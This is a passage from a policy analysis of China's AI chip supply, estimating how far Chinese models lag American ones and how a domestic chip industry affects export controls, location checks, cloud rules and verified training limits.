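| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | June 2026 | About 6 months |
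| GLM-5.2, hacking tasks (CAISI) | June 2026 | About 4 months |

Most of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the choice of benchmarks. On a public test of software repair, the model solved 74% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the private result is probably a better measure of ability. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

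Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, shows that one model's lag can vary widely between kinds of work. It beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding (building web pages and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it took full control of the target program in none of 41 hacking tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average.

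By late November opinion had changed, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Seven months is still a reasonable middle estimate for the whole period, but the lag behind models that American developers have trained but not released is presumably longer.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

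The formula gives a seven-month lag only if Chinese developers have about 39% of the leader's compute without algorithmic progress, or about 21% if shared algorithms triple effective compute each year. Several factors could explain the difference between those figures and 1/16 (about 6%).

Better methods are the clearest way developers have gotten more capability from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, yet it scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with GPT-4's 126. Chinese developers learned some of these methods from published research and invented others.

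National totals also exaggerate the gap between individual developers. Epoch AI calculates that the top American laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Five laboratories sharing 10 million H100e would have 2 million each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e. If one Chinese laboratory could use a seventh of that, it would have a fifth as much compute as the average American laboratory, and the formula with shared algorithms would give seven months. The one-seventh share is invented, so the match is partly luck.

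A chip shortage may limit how many people can use Chinese models before it affects how good the models are, because a laboratory short of compute can turn away customers before it cuts back on training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 for lack of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

Counts of companies' openly owned chips leave out smuggled and rented ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented compute is even harder to count. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, a range too wide to show how large China's disadvantage is.

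Finally, Chinese developers can distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as a deliberate Chinese campaign. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, also says Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones because of distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in that explanation.

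The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible because public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so provide fewer examples to copy. But the results would look the same if the laboratory had simply spent less effort on hacking.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. They matter for chip policy because most of them would continue if China had somewhat fewer chips. Distillation can shorten a developer's lag but cannot take it past the model it is copying.

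### What the withheld H200s cost in time

The same formula gives the effect of a change in the follower's compute:

change in lag (years) = ln(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ ln(g)

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about 18% to Chinese developers' compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would shorten their lag by about five weeks, or about three weeks if algorithms are shared.

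Chinese developers would lose more time if they could no longer rent chips abroad. Losing all of the roughly 1 million H100e they were expected to rent by the end of 2026 would lengthen the lag by 1.6 to 2.7 months. Strict enforcement of the American rule of November 2026 could therefore delay Chinese models more than Beijing's import policy does. Without the rented chips, the H200s would add about 26% instead of 18%.

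These estimates assume that developers spread the chips evenly over all their work. If Beijing instead gave every H200 to a few laboratories for training, and this doubled their training compute, their lag would fall by three to five months. Under the limited training permits that officials considered, the laboratories would get much of this benefit with fewer imports.

### When later chips repay the loss

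Protection could still benefit China if it speeds up domestic chip production enough. The 600,000 H200s equal about two thirds of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, measured in H100e. Suppose Beijing turns away that many H200s in each of two years and, as a result, domestic output grows 75% a year instead of 60%, starting from 0.9 million H100e a year.

| Year | Output at 60% growth | Output at 75% growth | Total gain so far | Total loss so far | Gain, adjusted | Loss, adjusted |
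|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.76 | 0.59 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.82 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5.90 | 8.44 | 4.27 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

All figures are in millions of H100e. The total gain passes the total loss in year three. If Beijing kept turning away 600,000 chips every year, the gain would not pass the loss until year four. If protection did not change the growth rate, the gain would stay at zero and China would never recover the loss.

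Counting chips this way treats an H100e in year three as equal to one in year zero. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so an H100e delivered in year three is about a sixteenth as large a share of the world's new compute as one delivered in year zero. The last two columns of the table adjust for this by dividing each year's chips by the growth in world sales since year zero.

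After that adjustment, the gain from protection never makes up for the loss. Even if the two growth rates continued forever, the adjusted gain would approach 0.5 million H100e, short of the 0.84 million lost. This result depends on how fast the world market grows. If sales only doubled each year, the gain would exceed the loss in year seven.

The example also uses larger gains from protection than the forecast in the previous section. In the example, reserving the market raises output by 20% in year two and 43% in year four, while the forecast was 3% in 2028 and 12% in 2030. With the forecast figures, the unadjusted gain would take until around the end of 2030 to reach about 1.2 million H100e, enough to cover two years of lost H200s.

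Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on what China wants the chips for. A laboratory trying to match the frontier has to keep up with rivals' growing compute, so late chips are worth less to it. The compute that a bank or hospital needs to run a model of fixed quality doesn't depend on what American laboratories buy. Late chips may even be worth more to these users, because better algorithms will let each chip do more work.

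Protection looks better when the gain is measured in months, because the lag depends on the percentage change in China's own compute. If that compute rose 12% in 2030, the lag would shorten by two to four weeks, nearly as much as the H200s would shorten it now. However, the forecast 12% increase covers only chips made that year. Developers will also use older, imported and rented chips, so their total compute would rise by less than 12%.

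### Effects on the leading developers

When chips are scarce, other buyers can use the ones that China refuses. Nvidia is expected to make the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, so 600,000 H200s represent about 2.6% of its output. If Nvidia used the memory and packaging for those H200s to make chips for other customers, and leading developers' compute rose by 2.6%, frontier capabilities would arrive about six days earlier. If all of the extra chips went to those developers, the gain might be closer to two weeks.

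This would slightly lengthen China's lag, on top of the delay to its own models. But it applies only to chips that Nvidia has yet to make or can resell, so the H200s sitting in Hong Kong help neither side.

The effect could grow. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, partly because they have been taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of the supply, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the same 2.6% would equal about ten days of growth instead of six.

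Chinese competition could affect the leading developers more than losing a few diverted chips would, but it is unclear whether it would speed them up or slow them down. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a broad comparison of text answers. Cheaper rivals may take revenue that American developers would have spent on compute, but they may also push those developers to train and release models sooner. If reserving the chip market delays Chinese models by a few weeks, it weakens both effects a little.

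### Chinese chips abroad

Exports of Chinese AI chips would not advance frontier AI capabilities at current volumes. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output despite the shortage at home, foreign buyers would get about 88,000 H100e, or 0.4% of Nvidia's output. A tenth of the output in the central forecast for all Chinese makers in 2030 would be 800,000 H100e, less than 1% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

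Such exports could matter more for running models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. A user would need at least ten Ascend 950DTs, each with 144 gigabytes of memory, to hold one copy, and more to serve many people. A country with few Nvidia chips could use several thousand Ascends to run its own copies of a strong model. The importing country would get useful AI sooner, but while chips are scarce, every exported Ascend would leave Chinese developers with less compute.

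### Open-weight models

China is now the main source of open-weight models, which other countries can use without training their own. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese.

For countries without a leading developer, these models can also be more dependable than American services, because a government cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government told a leading developer in June 2026 to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

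Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a simple way to compare open weights with other routes to a capability. The model is about withholding AI systems, but it works for chips too. Each route has a rate λ, and the average wait for that route alone is 1/λ years. If the routes are independent, the rates add up:

average wait in years = 1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Suppose a country can get a capability in three ways, with invented rates of 0.25 a year for training its own model, 0.25 for distillation and 1.5 for using foreign open weights. The average wait is then six months. If a chip shortage halves the training rate, the wait grows by less than two weeks. If developers instead stop releasing open weights, the wait grows to two years.

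However, the routes are partly linked. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a delay to Chinese training also delays what everyone else can download. If reservation holds back Chinese models by a month, the rest of the world could wait up to a month longer, unless developers elsewhere release something as good. This is probably the main way China's chip policy affects the worldwide spread of capabilities.

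Reservation might speed the spread of AI capabilities by making Chinese laboratories more willing to publish their models' weights. A company that lacks the chips to serve its own users can still gain customers and influence if others run its models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, links China's open approach partly to limits on its hardware. But DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1 before Beijing began to reserve the market in earnest, so reservation cannot be the original reason for this openness.

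Chinese developers may also stop publishing their best work. In 2025, Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max model only as an online service, although it released the weights of other models. BOFIT notes that Chinese AI companies earn little and that giving models away depends largely on future sales of cloud and support services. If those sales disappoint, companies may keep their best models to themselves, which would slow the spread of AI far more than the loss of 600,000 H200s.

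## What a second chip supply does to export controls and compute governance

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by controlling chips and the data centres that hold them. It is practical only because few companies can make the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of goods under nuclear export controls. Most of the AI suppliers are in the United States or allied countries. A Chinese industry adds only a company or two to each step, but those companies answer to the Chinese government.

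The US government's control weakens over China as total Chinese chip output grows, and over third countries as China exports more chips. Exports that are small by Chinese standards can be large for the country that buys them. The table gives rough estimates of how large the Chinese supply would have to be to make each lever ineffective.

| Lever | What it depends on | Fails over China at | Fails over third countries at |
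|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | No rival seller of good chips | About 20 million H100e a year (in 2028) | Exports of about 0.5 million H100e a year |
| Machine export controls | Few toolmakers, all in allied countries | A working Chinese version of every essential machine | The same machines, offered for export |
| Location checks | American chips | No particular size | No particular size |
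| Built-in limits and off-switches | Buyers with no other choice | Enough chips for the buyer's own needs | Enough exports for the buyer's own needs |
| Cloud rules | Data centres that want American chips | About 1 million extra H100e | About 1,500 Ascend 950s per cluster |
| Verified training limits (10²⁶ operations) | A count of nearly all large chip stocks | About 39,000 uncounted H100e | About 39,000 uncounted H100e |

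### Export controls on chips

Suppose Chinese companies would buy a tenth of Nvidia's output if both governments allowed it. In 2028 that would be about 10 million H100e, four times the central forecast for all Chinese makers. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the time that controls cost China is roughly

months lost = 12 × ln(1 + withheld imports ÷ domestic output) ÷ ln(5)

For 2028, the formula gives a loss of 12 months. To cut that to three months, Chinese makers would have to produce the equivalent of about 20 million H100s that year, eight times the forecast. The formula somewhat overstates the loss because it ignores China's older, smuggled and rented chips.

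Chinese chip output is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster, so controls may limit China more in 2028 than they do now. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for stricter controls, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Third countries could escape US export controls much sooner. If ten governments each wanted 50,000 H100e, the total of 500,000 would be more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, but only about 6% of the central forecast for Chinese output in 2030. Beijing might also export chips before its own developers had enough, if it valued the influence. These countries would mostly use the chips to run models, so Washington would lose the ability to restrict who runs AI long before it lost the ability to restrict who trains frontier models.

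### Export controls on machines

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that toolmakers build them in small lots and that they are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Chips are small, and factories make them by the million. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million dies for its Ascend chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would provide about 0.8 million H100e, nearly as much as Huawei's entire output in 2026.

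Export controls on chipmaking machines depend on allied cooperation, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential equipment. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, found large gaps between American and allied rules. The Dutch controls covered only a few products, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules singled out China.

Controls on chipmaking machines weaken only if China can supply its own machines, not merely its own chips. A production line needs every essential type of machine, so China could make most of its own equipment and still depend on foreign suppliers. These controls also limit how many chips China can make, so if they hold, the other levers last longer.

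### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". Applied to China, this becomes an argument for selling chips there, which depends on five premises:

1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if Washington allows it.
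2. Each American chip they buy replaces a Chinese one.
3. Chinese chipmakers that sell less improve more slowly.
4. Developers who rely on American chips cannot easily leave, so Washington gains leverage.
5. These benefits outweigh the AI capabilities that China gains from the chips.

Chinese companies want the chips, but they also need Beijing's permission, and Beijing has kept most of the H200s out. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that China will never allow lasting reliance on American technology. It says Chinese official guidance and state media treated the H20 as temporary and disposable even after Washington allowed its sale.

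Chinese chipmakers already sell nearly everything they can produce, because memory supply limits their output. An extra Nvidia chip in 2026 would therefore mostly have added to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. This is a more basic problem with the claim that American chips replace Chinese ones.

Supporters of sales can answer that competition would still reduce Huawei's profits. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and raised prices by 20–50% in the autumn. If competition had reversed such an increase on all of those sales, Huawei would have lost $2–4 billion a year that it could have spent on research or on helping suppliers expand. But part of the extra revenue goes to memory smugglers, so Chinese industry would lose less than that.

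Nvidia's sales to China might also discourage future investment, because a new memory factory is less attractive if Nvidia could win back Huawei's customers before it opens. But Washington has stopped and restarted these sales before, and Chinese investors can reasonably expect it to do so again, so the sales are a weak deterrent to long-term investment.

The best argument that access to Nvidia chips holds Huawei back is probably about software. Chinese engineers who can use Nvidia chips have less reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software, which matters even when Huawei cannot make more chips. The effect is limited for now because leading Chinese laboratories have done most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips anyway, often abroad.

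Together, these effects are roughly the reverse of China's gain from reserving its market, which is 3% of output in 2028 and 12% in 2030 in the central forecast. But the H200s in Hong Kong would add about 18% to Chinese developers' compute almost immediately. On those figures, China gains more than it loses if the chips are sold. Selling Blackwells would hurt Huawei more, but it would also give Chinese developers much more compute.

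The case for sales therefore depends heavily on leverage, which is hard to use. Washington can threaten to cut off supplies, but if it does so, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies learn to buy elsewhere. Chinese developers may rely on Nvidia's software for longer than they rely on any one shipment, though Beijing can shorten that reliance by requiring them to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

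### Do export controls defeat themselves?

Critics argue that export controls made China try harder, that the extra effort will produce more than the controls took away, and that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. CSIS makes a version of this case in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, warning that heavily subsidised Chinese research could leapfrog current technology.

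FDD replies that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, citing the chip investment fund China set up in 2014. Even so, China probably tried harder after the controls, and Huawei clearly had to.

But the effort inspired by the controls had not made up for Huawei's memory shortage by 2026. Even on a cautious reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate, that would have required more than doubling Huawei's output that year. The effort may make up for the shortage in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers and memory makers catch up.

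The argument that export controls defeat themselves is more convincing for controls on finished chips than for controls on machines and memory. Banning Nvidia chip sales gives Huawei customers, but Huawei cannot serve them if memory sales are banned too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lenient ones allow constant evasion. The model shows that controls can defeat themselves, but not whether the American ones have.

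Losing Chinese sales hurts toolmakers more than it hurts Nvidia. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell much of what China does not buy to other customers, but a toolmaker may not find another buyer for a machine meant for a Chinese factory. CSIS also notes that Western companies that do less business in China reportedly find it harder to track the industry there, so anyone trying to count Chinese chips would have less information.

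### Location checks

How well chip controls work depends on how well they are enforced. Huang had earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he conceded at the December hearing that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

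A chip can help prove where it is. A server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can cause it, so inspectors need servers near where the chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. A version that could resist someone who takes the chip apart would need more research.

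This check is just as useful when Chinese chips are available, because it is meant to find American ones. Chinese chips may even reduce smuggling by giving buyers in China an alternative. They are a bigger problem for functions that restrict the owner. In one design Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Buyers who can get adequate chips elsewhere have a reason to avoid such a product.

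The US bill to require location checks on advanced chips has become less demanding since lawmakers introduced it. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025 and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) from 15 May. The original House text would have given the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification. A July substitute, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also accept on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips.

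The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the export control agency would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). An amendment dated June 2026 would begin with an assessment of possible security mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them (House Rules Committee, 2026).

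The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm this, though his account fits the published engineering estimates.

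Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that day that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act had been one of three bills under consideration in November.

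### How a location check can encourage protection

The Chip Security Act gave Beijing an argument for keeping American chips out. Twelve weeks after the Senate version appeared, China's internet regulator cited proposals like it when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

The regulator's suspicion had some basis. A location check does not need an off-switch, but Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", which would disable a chip that cannot prove where it is. A Chinese buyer would find it hard to confirm that a chip with a location check could not also be disabled remotely. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could switch off.

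The bill probably did not cause China to protect its chip industry by itself. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years, and it later allowed several internet companies to import about 10,000 H200s each, which it probably would not have done if it considered the chips a grave security risk. Even so, lawmakers who want both location checks and Chinese reliance on American chips have conflicting goals. Audits and company certifications are less likely to create this conflict because they leave the chip unchanged, but they are slower and depend more on trust.

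### Rules for cloud providers

A cloud rule requires data centre operators to identify their customers and refuse some of them. Operators already have much of the information they need. Ansari notes that they record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it. But a determined customer can split its work among several operators, and nobody has properly tested the software against customers who deliberately disguise their work.

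Washington can enforce such rules abroad because the operators want American chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in December that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November 2026 rule responds by requiring chip exporters and data centre operators to get licences.

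An operator that buys only Ascends has no American chips to license. The US rule begins to apply at about 760 H100s. About 1,500 Ascend 950s would match that computing power, and Huawei can already spare that many. But Chinese developers rented roughly 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output. They would also gain little by renting Ascends in Malaysia, since they can use Ascends at home without an American licence.

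Chinese chips weaken cloud rules mainly in third countries. An operator in Malaysia whose customers are happy to use Huawei's Ascend chips could ignore the threat of losing access to Nvidia's. Most operators would probably not take that risk while Nvidia's chips are much better and Huawei's are hard to get.

### Verified limits on training

International limits on training require the most control over the chip supply chain. Belfield proposes an agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let a country import advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) goes further and describes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set size through chip registries, production limits and caps built into the hardware.

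A modest number of uncounted chips could be enough to break a low limit on training compute. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, it completes 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which some governments have proposed extra scrutiny, would take about 39,000 H100s over the same period. Their combined computing power is about 4% of that of Huawei's 2026 output.

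But China could already break such a limit without Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, 17 times the number needed. Washington cannot impose this limit by refusing to sell China chips, so Beijing would have to agree to it. Breaking a limit ten times as high would take 390,000 H100s, which would be harder to hide because they would use more power.

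A Chinese chip supply matters more for countries' incentives to join Belfield's agreement. The agreement rewards members with access to advanced chips, and that access is worth less to a country that can buy them from China. If China stayed outside the agreement and exported the equivalent of half a million H100s a year, smaller countries could stay outside too.

On-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and four more years to make it widespread. If they had started in early 2026, chips with metering would become common only between mid-2031 and early 2034, when Chinese makers may be producing far more than they do now. An early agreement would therefore have to depend mostly on inspectors, who can visit data centres without waiting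 for new chips.

### A state with its own chips

A chip supply under China's own control could also make limits easier to agree on. China is unlikely to accept a system in which Washington could switch off Chinese data centres. If it had its own supply, both sides could open their factories and data centres to inspection without either depending on the other's goodwill. Beijing could also enforce a limit at home through a few companies, since SMIC makes most of the country's advanced processors. Belfield counts one to three companies at each step of the chip supply chain. One more at each step would make two to four, still fewer than the minimum of six for nuclear goods.

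However, even if a limit could be enforced, a self-sufficient China might not want one. It would no longer need an agreement to get chips, so it would accept a limit only for other reasons, perhaps because it feared dangerous AI or wanted to restrain American developers. Controlling its own factories would also give it more ways to cheat. Ansari warns that a government could have hidden functions added during design or production, which would affect far more chips than tampering with them one by one.

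Inspectors would also need a very accurate count. The 39,000 H100e in the example are about 4% of Huawei's 2026 output but only 0.5% of the central forecast for all Chinese makers in 2030. An outsider who did not know SMIC's exact yield could easily miss that many. The same amount is less than 0.2% of Nvidia's 2026 output, so China would have even more reason to doubt an American count.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology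 would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft is some evidence that Beijing is willing to regulate its AI companies for reasons other than growth, but it restricts exports, not training within China. Countries that turn to Chinese suppliers to avoid American rules will need Beijing's approval instead of Washington's if the final list covers the computing clusters they want.
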